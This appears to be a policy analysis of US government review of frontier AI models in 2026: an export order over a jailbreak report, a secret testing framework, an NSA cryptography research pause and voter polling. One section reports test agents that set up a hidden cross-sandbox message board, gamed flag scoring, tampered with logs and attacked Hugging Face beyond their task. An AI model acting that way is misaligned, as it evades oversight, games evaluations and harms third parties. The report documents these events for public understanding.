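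Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. But a White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

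Anthropic is probably right about what the report demonstrated, since outsiders without an obvious stake agreed with it and anyone can test the weaker models. The officials' worry was still reasonable, because they could not yet know how much else the technique would unlock. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

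### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, and its technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, although many security experts believe no developer can build them.

The talks went better once they became technical. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists and met Lutnick, while Amodei reduced friction by taking a "hands-off role" in the talks with Commerce, according to Fortune (2026). Another source told Axios that Amodei never stepped aside. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official said CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and asked for more.

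On 26 June Lutnick sent Brown a second letter. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. Axios reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, selected users had access to Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, while nobody had access to Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. That makes sense only if the main concern was who had access.

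Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added the filter against Amazon's technique, at the cost of blocking more harmless programming requests. It also announced four commitments in Anthropic's account of the settlement:

- Government testers will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and Anthropic staff will work beside them.
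- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and show them its reports on misuse before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that other tools lack, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two criteria. The sides had no such scale in June, and having one might have shortened the dispute.

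Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's statement that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd because the administration had disclaimed licensing four weeks earlier. Wider access to Mythos 5 also remained subject to discussion with officials after the controls ended.

#### Kessler's testimony

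Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had received no interagency review because is-informed letters do not need the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm that Jassy had called. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

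The White House, the Treasury and the NSA were all involved alongside Commerce on the day, but the government skipped the formal review, in which departments with different interests put objections on record. The State Department, for example, might have asked what would happen to allies who were using Mythos to repair their own systems. It is also unclear how much testing the government did before the letter. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", which could mean Friday morning or the following week.

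### Alarm, feud or improvisation

There are three common explanations for the order. Officials may have been truly alarmed about security, they may have wanted to punish a company they disliked, or a few of them may have improvised without a settled policy. Each explanation implies something different about which company officials would choose, how quickly they would act, how they would treat similar models and what the terms of release would be.

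| | Alarm | Feud | Improvisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Whoever has the most dangerous model with a known flaw | Anthropic, however small the flaw | Whoever a complaint happens to name |
| Speed | Fast, after a technical check | Whenever a pretext appears | Fast, with little checking |
| Similar models | The same limits | No limits on rivals | Limits that vary by case |
| Terms of release | A fix that testers have confirmed | Concessions on the old quarrel | Demands that shift during the talks |

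The choice of Anthropic fits all three, so it is weaker evidence than critics of the administration assume. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. But in May, Axios had described GPT-5.5, which was on public sale, as matching the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was newer, so the official may have been right about its full abilities. Still, Jassy had warned Bessent about all the frontier models, and officials acted on only one. Improvisation alone does not explain the choice well either, because the NSA had been pressing for controls on Anthropic before Amazon called.

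The speed makes it somewhat less likely that the feud explains the order. Officials looking for a pretext would have had no reason to spend an afternoon asking Anthropic to make the order unnecessary. Even if they gave a 90-minute ultimatum because Anthropic was bound to refuse it, they had no need to let it lapse. The NSA's check took less than a day, which could reflect either alarm or improvisation, depending on how thorough it was, which nobody outside the government knows.

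The feud explanation is weakest on the treatment of similar models. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request, so a company with much better relations with the White House faced restrictions too. If alarm drove the government's decisions, GPT-5.6 should have been treated like Fable 5, and in substance it was. Officials asked both companies first. OpenAI agreed, but Anthropic did not and received an order. The exception is GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale although, by Anthropic's account, it could do everything that Amazon's report showed. Both the improvisation and feud explanations predict that kind of inconsistency.

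The terms of release also count against the feud as the explanation for the order. The published terms don't address the uses of Claude that Anthropic and the Pentagon had quarrelled over, and Commerce lifted the controls while the Pentagon still had Anthropic on its blacklist. CAISI and the NSA spent more than two weeks testing fixes, which would be a lot of effort if the security concern were only a pretext. On the other hand, officials first asked for safeguards that could not fail, then settled for a filter against one technique. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said on the night of the order that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. When Lutnick eased the controls, he credited Anthropic's safeguards and the progress of the talks. The 30-day deadline for the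 government's work on its systems fell on 2 July, so it may have influenced the timing, but the official reasons for release do not mention it.

There is good independent evidence that the order was improvised. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Sacks had stepped back from daily work and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy were about to leave. Bessent and Cairncross disagreed over who should lead. The order also conflicted with the administration's own programme for exporting AI to allies. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the order "baffling" given that the same government was loosening controls on chips for China. Kessler's bureau had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, so the order probably did not come out of the bureau's normal work.

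Lawfare criticised the reliance on a chief executive's phone calls. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued that without an agency to check what a private company says, its claims can determine what the government does. His argument does not depend on the retaliation theory, although he thinks a fair observer could suspect personal animosity. Amazon's incentives are unclear because it had invested billions of dollars in the company it reported.

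The best explanation is that officials acted out of alarm and improvised most of their response. Their alarm could have been justified even though the government had no procedure for acting on it, and the executive order it had just written did not provide one. Bad relations with Anthropic probably had a marginal influence on the Friday afternoon, when officials had to decide whether to believe Amodei's claim that the flaw was minor. Some in the White House had argued for giving the company another chance and felt let down. "They screwed us", one official complained. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order, although the order was ten days old, voluntary and not yet in operation. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if nobody could make the model jailbreak-proof, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone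 feels safe, secure and happy".

Bove reports that another reason for the quick settlement was that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off. That gave officials leverage that depended little on the strength of their legal case. It may also explain why Anthropic offered so much cooperation beyond the repair. Kessler told the committee that other developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. By 1 July, no developer on good terms with the White House was known to have refused a similar request. Such a refusal would make it clearer how much of the June order was personal.

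## Government review of unreleased models since late June 2026

Customers noticed the June order against Anthropic within hours. Since then, officials have mostly dealt with frontier models in private, and developers have mostly cooperated. Company announcements and agency notices document some of what happened. The more serious claims, that the government has rejected models and halted research, come largely from anonymous sources.

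### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick's second letter let selected organisations back onto Mythos 5. In its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said that it had shown the government the model's capabilities beforehand and that, "at their request", it was starting with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch.

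These two statements are the best evidence from the period because a named company made them in writing while the request was in force. Together they establish that officials made the request and that OpenAI changed its plans as a result, which is intervention at level 2.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The phrase is the reporter's, and GPT-5.6 had no published standard to meet, because officials had until August to design the review process that the executive order called for. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, therefore goes too far in concluding that this formalised government approval of releases. But OpenAI did cooperate, and delayed general sales by 12 days. Anthropic's Mythos 5, by comparison, was switched off completely for 14 days and its Fable 5 for 18. Any developer comparing the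 two cases could see that cooperating was less disruptive.

The think tank is also "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. Nobody outside OpenAI can be certain of its reasons, but the circumstances support the inference. Altman plainly disliked the delay, yet he accepted it while Anthropic's public model was still offline.

### Choosing who gets a model first

The executive order's clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws is called Gold Eagle. Coordinating repairs makes officials care which defenders get a powerful model before everyone else, though it doesn't restrict any developer. In July, press reports described officials choosing who got early access.

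Developers seem to have varying amounts of choice over their partners. OpenAI wrote only that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI picked them and sent a list. Under the executive order, the developer and the government choose partners together. For Mythos 5, Commerce held the list and could change it at any time.

Early access is worth money. A bank that can use a new model to search its own software for flaws in June is safer than a competitor that has to wait until July, and a security company on the list can sell work that its rivals can't do. Officials who pick the early users therefore give them a commercial advantage, even if they think only about defence. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and denies it to the Democrats.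 It has no evidence of anything like that, but the example exposes a weakness in the design, because an organisation that officials left out for political reasons could not prove it without seeing the list and the criteria.

### The unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the testing framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The official would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that on 4 August the White House discussed the framework with those three, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and that the companies at the meeting accepted it.

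The outline comes from the executive order. The details come from press reports and unnamed people familiar with the process:

- The framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and present national-security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that it clearly defines neither condition.
- For the review of up to 30 days, officials want a model that is as close to launch-ready as possible.
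- A mix of administration officials carries out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

Nolan takes the last phrase to refer to the developer's own staff. If so, the government would be restricting a company's internal use of its own model, which belongs at level 5. But the phrase might only mean that few government employees can access the model. This reading seems more likely, because the framework was supposed to cover insider risk and the protection of intellectual property during government access.

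Testing a launch-ready model makes sense if officials want to know what customers will get, since developers adjust safeguards until release. But delay hurts the company most at that point, and the developer may have used the model internally for months before officials see it.

If a restriction gains four or five months, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's progress suggests, a full 30-day review would use up between a fifth and a quarter of that time, unless Chinese developers depend on copying the American model. Defenders lose little if they can use the model during the review, but under the order, trusted partners get it only after the 30 days.

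#### Open-weight models

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Some American developers could benefit, since they would face fewer obstacles than the leaders they are trying to catch. But Nolan also found people who feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. Even companies that publish weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

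Excluding open models is odd on security grounds. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. A voluntary American framework would not reach the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, but that doesn't explain why officials would leave out American ones. They may have thought that no American open model was close enough to the frontier to be worth reviewing.

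#### Why the text is secret

The executive order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. This is a preference, not a security reason for withholding the framework's text.

A freedom-of-information lawsuit has not made the review process public, and by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director was refusing to release key documents. The refusal implies that the framework is more than an oral understanding, but accounts of its terms still rely on unnamed sources. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders still could not answer in October: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.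 The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested several American models.

Secrecy also affects the companies, because officials can change unpublished terms without telling anyone, and a developer that suspects it is being treated worse than a competitor has nothing to compare its own terms with. The few companies that have seen the text have an advantage over the rest. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it.

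### Who carries out the review

Officially, the civilian testing centre, CAISI, still runs the voluntary agreements, but the Associated Press wrote in November that its staff were informally reporting to the White House. VandeHei (2026), the chief executive of Axios, wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models "more thoroughly than publicly known" and is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models by attacking them.

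That is probably true of secret work on codes and intrusions, but it is doubtful as a general claim, because CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 in May was careful and technically demanding. However, that assessment was of a released model, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer check its work, whatever skills its staff have kept.

Informal reporting lines make an approval less dependable. Even in June, people close to Anthropic disagreed about whether the government had approved Fable 5. If a mix of officials now reviews models, a company can satisfy the testers and still face an objection from someone at the Treasury or the White House. The company then has good reason to keep asking until nobody objects, but no obvious way to know when it has reached that point.

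In October Trump put a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The reporter VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on models "almost certainly played a role" in the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. The force's membership extends to consumer protection and federal personnel, which suggests a broader purpose than reviewing models. Nothing made public so far gives the force power over a model's release. It is due to produce a report, which could recommend formalizing the review. For now its main effect may be to let one official coordinate both AI policy and the intelligence agencies that supply much of the secret evidence about AI.

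### A voluntary accord and a president opposed to regulation

On 29 September the leading developers agreed to a voluntary White House accord that has no penalties. In a written statement, Clayton summarised the commitment as acting "responsibly and in the best interest of the American people and the world" (quoted in Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). It would be hard to show that a company had breached wording this general.

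The promise is evidence against the idea that Washington has built a licensing system, because a government that could already stop any release would have little use for a promise it can't enforce. Trump has also consistently opposed regulation in public. He campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, and his June order disclaimed mandatory licensing.

The accord has no penalties, but officials can still use it to remind companies of their promises when the government wants something from them. On 5 December, during a week of alarm about encryption, Clayton said it was "critical" that the companies behave "as they committed" in the accord. If a company broke its promise, the penalties would have to come from elsewhere, such as export law, which supplied them in June.

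Trump's opposition to regulation is also compatible with heavy government review behind closed doors. A US official said Lutnick took Anthropic's models offline at Trump's direction. VandeHei found it "not entirely clear" why the administration hides the extent of its scrutiny. One plausible reason is that disclosing it would contradict what the president has told voters and the industry. If that is right, his public statements are a better guide to what the administration will put into law than to what it will ask companies to do.

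### The pause in code-breaking research

In the autumn, the government apparently went beyond reviewing finished or nearly finished models and asked companies to stop a line of research.

The encryption that protects bank logins, private messages and much else relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. A shortcut to one of those problems would weaken every system that depends on it. Repairing one program would not help, so the owners of those systems would have to switch to a different method. NIST has standards ready for this, known as post-quantum cryptography and designed to withstand future quantum computers.

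#### What the companies told the government

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses in some of the codes that the internet relies on. The companies confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said that they promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

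VandeHei, who does not name his sources, reports that in private conversations over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI about much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. He says the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

#### The request to stop

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the New York Times, which broke the story on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA.

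Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google had also nearly stopped its cryptography research in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* separately reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography.

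The limits of the pause are unclear. On 30 November, well after Anthropic had supposedly stopped, it published a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic may have done that work before October, or the NSA may have been worried only about the older encryption that most of the internet still uses.

#### A confusing week

On 2 December the NSA urged owners of national-security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its notice, quoted in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), referred to discoveries that frontier companies had disclosed to the government. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later, and noted that some hardware is difficult to update once in use.

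The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA issued a calmer statement saying the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call to upgrade.

People were confused because the NSA was telling everyone to adopt post-quantum encryption as fast as possible two days after Anthropic had announced an attack on it. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. "People don't need to hoard food," a US official told Caputo and colleagues. The joint statement of 5 December cleared up part of the confusion by explaining that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the published attack.

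The companies did not announce a pause in that statement, but they said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes. They also defended the research, arguing that codes become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Given the reports of a pause, the statement looks like a polite objection to it.

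#### Rules under discussion

According to Reuters' two sources, the NSA is considering much stronger measures and has shown its proposals to the companies. Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would have to limit how commercial users can use their models for cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether the agency intends these as formal requirements or who would enforce them.

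Existing legal powers are poorly suited to the proposals. The deemed-export rule might keep foreign employees away from some of the work, but it does not restrict an American mathematician who shares results only with other Americans. A free-speech defence would also be strongest for theoretical research. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify discoveries made by some foreign cryptographers, who would then no longer be allowed to see them. Nuclear physicists have faced similar restrictions since 1946, but under a statute.

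#### What the NSA denies

On 8 December the NSA told Lotz (2026) on the record, in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said foreign intelligence services were targeting the companies' models, research and staff, and that it was working with the companies so they could develop the technology securely and "at full speed".

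The denial is broad, but in the passages Lotz quotes, the agency does not say that it never asked for a pause in cryptography research. An official could believe that halting one sensitive line of work would not slow AI as a whole. Altman did not confirm a pause, but his comments also make it hard to believe that there was no request at all. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how companies do this research and "who sees what when".

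The pause therefore very probably happened at OpenAI and probably at the other two. Although it is formally a request, it belongs at level 5 in substance because the government is influencing which experiments a developer runs. It would fully qualify as level 5 if the NSA made the clearances and the first look compulsory.

#### Whether the pause makes sense

The case for the pause is stronger than the case for switching off Fable 5. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but replacing the internet's encryption takes years. Even though they are hurrying, Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption until the first half of 2027. If Chinese spies stole a working attack before then, they could read some of the encrypted data they have already collected. Most laboratories are thought to protect their secrets poorly, so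 it may be safest to delay discovering such an attack.

However, a pause only helps if others don't do the same research first. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that technology companies and independent experts have argued that controls on research would damage national security. One of Reuters' sources compared the nearly two months that Anthropic has lost with estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. That comparison is rough, because the lead in cryptography may be longer or shorter than the lead in general ability.

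A pause on attacks against the new standards would be much harder to justify than a pause on attacks against the old codes. Pausing attacks on the old codes while everyone moves off them delays a danger and does little harm to defenders, who already know they have to move. But the world is about to depend on the new standards, and hidden weaknesses in them are easiest to deal with if they are found before the move is complete.

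The NSA's own interests make this harder to judge from outside. The agency breaks codes, so it can exploit a weakness that nobody else knows about, and it has tried before to steer public cryptography. Its conduct in this episode is somewhat reassuring. According to VandeHei, the agency issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected, which it would not have done if it mainly wanted to keep the weaknesses for itself.

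### Has review become licensing?

Critics with very different politics now describe the arrangement as de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Conner uses the same term, but he also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so his two pieces count as one opinion.

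The practices differ a good deal in strength and in how well anyone can document them:

| Practice | Level | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | None by itself | Executive order |
| Super Intelligence Force | None so far | Public announcement |
| September accord | 1 at most | Public commitment |
| Testing framework | 1, or 2 if officials use it to delay a launch | Executive order for the outline, unnamed sources for the terms |
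| GPT-5.6 preview | 2 | OpenAI and Altman, on the record |
| Choosing early users | 2, and 3 for Mythos 5 | Press reports; a Commerce letter for Mythos 5 |
| Rejecting unreleased models | 4 in practice, if true | One reporter, no source named |
| Pause in cryptography research | 5 in substance, by request | Unnamed sources, with some support from Altman |
| Clearances and an NSA first look | 5, if compulsory | Two unnamed sources |

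A fair test of de facto licensing is to ask whether a company that wants to launch a model would do so without government clearance, and what has happened to any company that tried.

GPT-5.6 is good evidence for the first part. OpenAI had the model ready and wanted to sell it to everyone, but waited until the government was satisfied. However, this is a single case from a two-week period when another company's models were under a binding order, and developers may have become bolder since.

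No case clearly shows what the government would do to a company that released a model over official objections. Officials knew about Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 and did not object, but the government punished the company for refusing to withdraw the model three days later. That is close enough to frighten a developer deciding whether to defy a request.

VandeHei writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA's scrutiny is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". If officials told developers not to release finished models and the developers obeyed, the government has something close to standing approval at level 4. But he names no model, company, date or source for the claim. He may mean only Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which officials are already known to have pulled back. Rejecting a frontier model would cause a huge commercial loss,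 so it is a little surprising that no customer, investor or engineer has mentioned a rejection. The NSA's denial that it slows technology is also weak evidence against the report, because an agency running a secret review would probably say the same thing.

De facto licensing is probably a fair description of how OpenAI and Anthropic now release their most capable closed models. The evidence for Google is thinner and mostly concerns its research. The description does not fit American open-weight developers, whom the framework does not seem to affect.

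The arrangement also gives companies less legal recourse than ordinary licensing. An agency that refuses a licence normally has to issue a decision, which the applicant can appeal. A developer that delays a launch because an official asked it to has received no decision, so it has little to challenge in court. Without formal decisions, the arrangement could weaken quickly. It depends on developers believing that refusing to wait would bring another letter like the one in June, and a few unpunished launches against officials' wishes would be enough to change their minds.

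## Public opinion, AI incidents and the 2026 elections

Public support could make the government's informal review of models more permanent, because Congress is more likely to write the practice into law if it hears from worried voters. But people who worry about AI don't necessarily worry about foreign spies, and their pressure could just as easily produce rules about chatbots, jobs or data centres.

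### What voters told pollsters

Support for regulation, support for security controls and the importance voters give to AI are separate things, because someone can want the government to test every frontier model and still vote entirely on food prices. The polls of autumn 2026 mostly measured how important AI was to voters.

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the main pre-election results. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) relays an NBC exit poll, and *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports another exit poll.

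| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, national, October | Most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| New York Times/Siena, battleground states, October | The same | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, national, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% picked AI |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centres mattered to your vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |
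| CBS exit polls, November | Building data centres in your community | Large majorities opposed |

The NBC figure is more than a hundred times the national Times figure, and the question wording explains most of the difference. The Times asked people to name one issue without giving them a list, so AI had to come to mind before everything else. NBC named the subject and asked how much it mattered, so a voter could call the economy, health care and AI all major factors. NBC also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a data centre being built nearby counts towards the 56%.

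Both numbers are right, but each suits one side of the argument, so industry groups quote the low one and their opponents quote the high one. AI's exact ranking in the Times poll, where it tied for 19th, means little because half of one per cent of a typical sample of 1,000 voters is five people.

None of these results shows how many voters want Washington to vet models or keep them from foreigners. Polls have long found that most Americans favour regulating AI, but respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and "regulation" can mean almost anything. Answers about security controls would depend just as much on the wording. Pollsters could describe the June order against Anthropic by asking "Should the government stop hostile countries from using American AI?" or "Should the government be able to switch off an AI service you use?", and they would probably get very different answers.

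Local ballots are better evidence of what people will support when their choice has consequences. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across 10 states, nearly 20 of them in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Such measures reach the ballot mostly where residents have already organised, so they overstate national opposition, but results this lopsided leave little doubt that national opinion leans against data centres.

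### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, running commands and using tools.) Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research wrote after six days inside OpenAI.

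OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. An agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow an attack, which the test's makers had not realised.

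- **8 July.** An agent with an impossible task discovered that the agents all fetched software from the same internal store, and that it could leave messages there by creating folders. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this message board.
- **8 and 9 July.** The agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let any of them produce a correct answer without doing the task. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says this took less than four hours. But they had read the paper describing the test, and expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and disqualify them.
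- **9 to 11 July.** Hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. They tried to swap the target program for an easier one and to tamper with the logs. Some deliberately ended their own runs to set off traps that might reveal how the scoring worked.
- **11 July.** One agent had found login credentials for Hugging Face and designed a malicious dataset that made the company's server hand over unrelated files. By the afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack.
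- **12 July.** The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended.

In all, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Their written reasoning shows that they joined the attack more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal the answers, and that they recognised it was outside their assigned task. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the flags they had on the first night would have been enough.

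OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. The agents reached five customer datasets. They also used another company's computing environment as a base for the attack. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the cloud provider Modal said that one of its customers had left the environment open to anyone on the internet.

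METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI cut nothing important without an explicit note. METR relied on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read much of the material, so its counts are approximate. It did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how far the damage went. OpenAI says that agents had been using hidden message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

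OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents set up their message board on the day Axios reported the government's "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The government's review of GPT-5.6 did not cover the prototype, and the federal testing framework, which asks for models as close to launch as possible, would have missed it too. Only level 5, control of research or laboratory security, would have covered it.

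### The states respond

State attorneys general were the first to react publicly. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Iowa Attorney General, Brenna Bird, said the company had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another firm. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania, Iowa and Alabama attorneys general are all Republicans.

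California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). His complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

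The financial penalties could be small. Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, although courts can count violations in ways that produce far larger sums. The request for court orders matters more, because a judge who granted it could dictate how OpenAI tests its models. That would be close to level 5 in substance, but it would rest on a state consumer law and involve no foreign adversary.

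The federal government has announced no comparable action. Officials may have dealt with OpenAI privately, as they do with most frontier matters, so public silence is weak evidence that they did nothing. Two House members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in, but their draft was dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill's reporting duty excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have required OpenAI to report this one.

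### Why June and the autumn, but apparently not July?

Three incidents in 2026 could each have led to federal action against a developer: Amazon's report of a jailbreak in June, the break-in in July, and the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found later in the year.

| | Jailbreak report | Hugging Face break-in | Encryption findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign adversary | Feared | None | Feared |
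| Harm done | None known | Intrusion at a real company | None known |
| Company | Anthropic, in a feud with the Pentagon | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google |
| Agency with legal power | Commerce, through export law | No obvious one | Doubtful |
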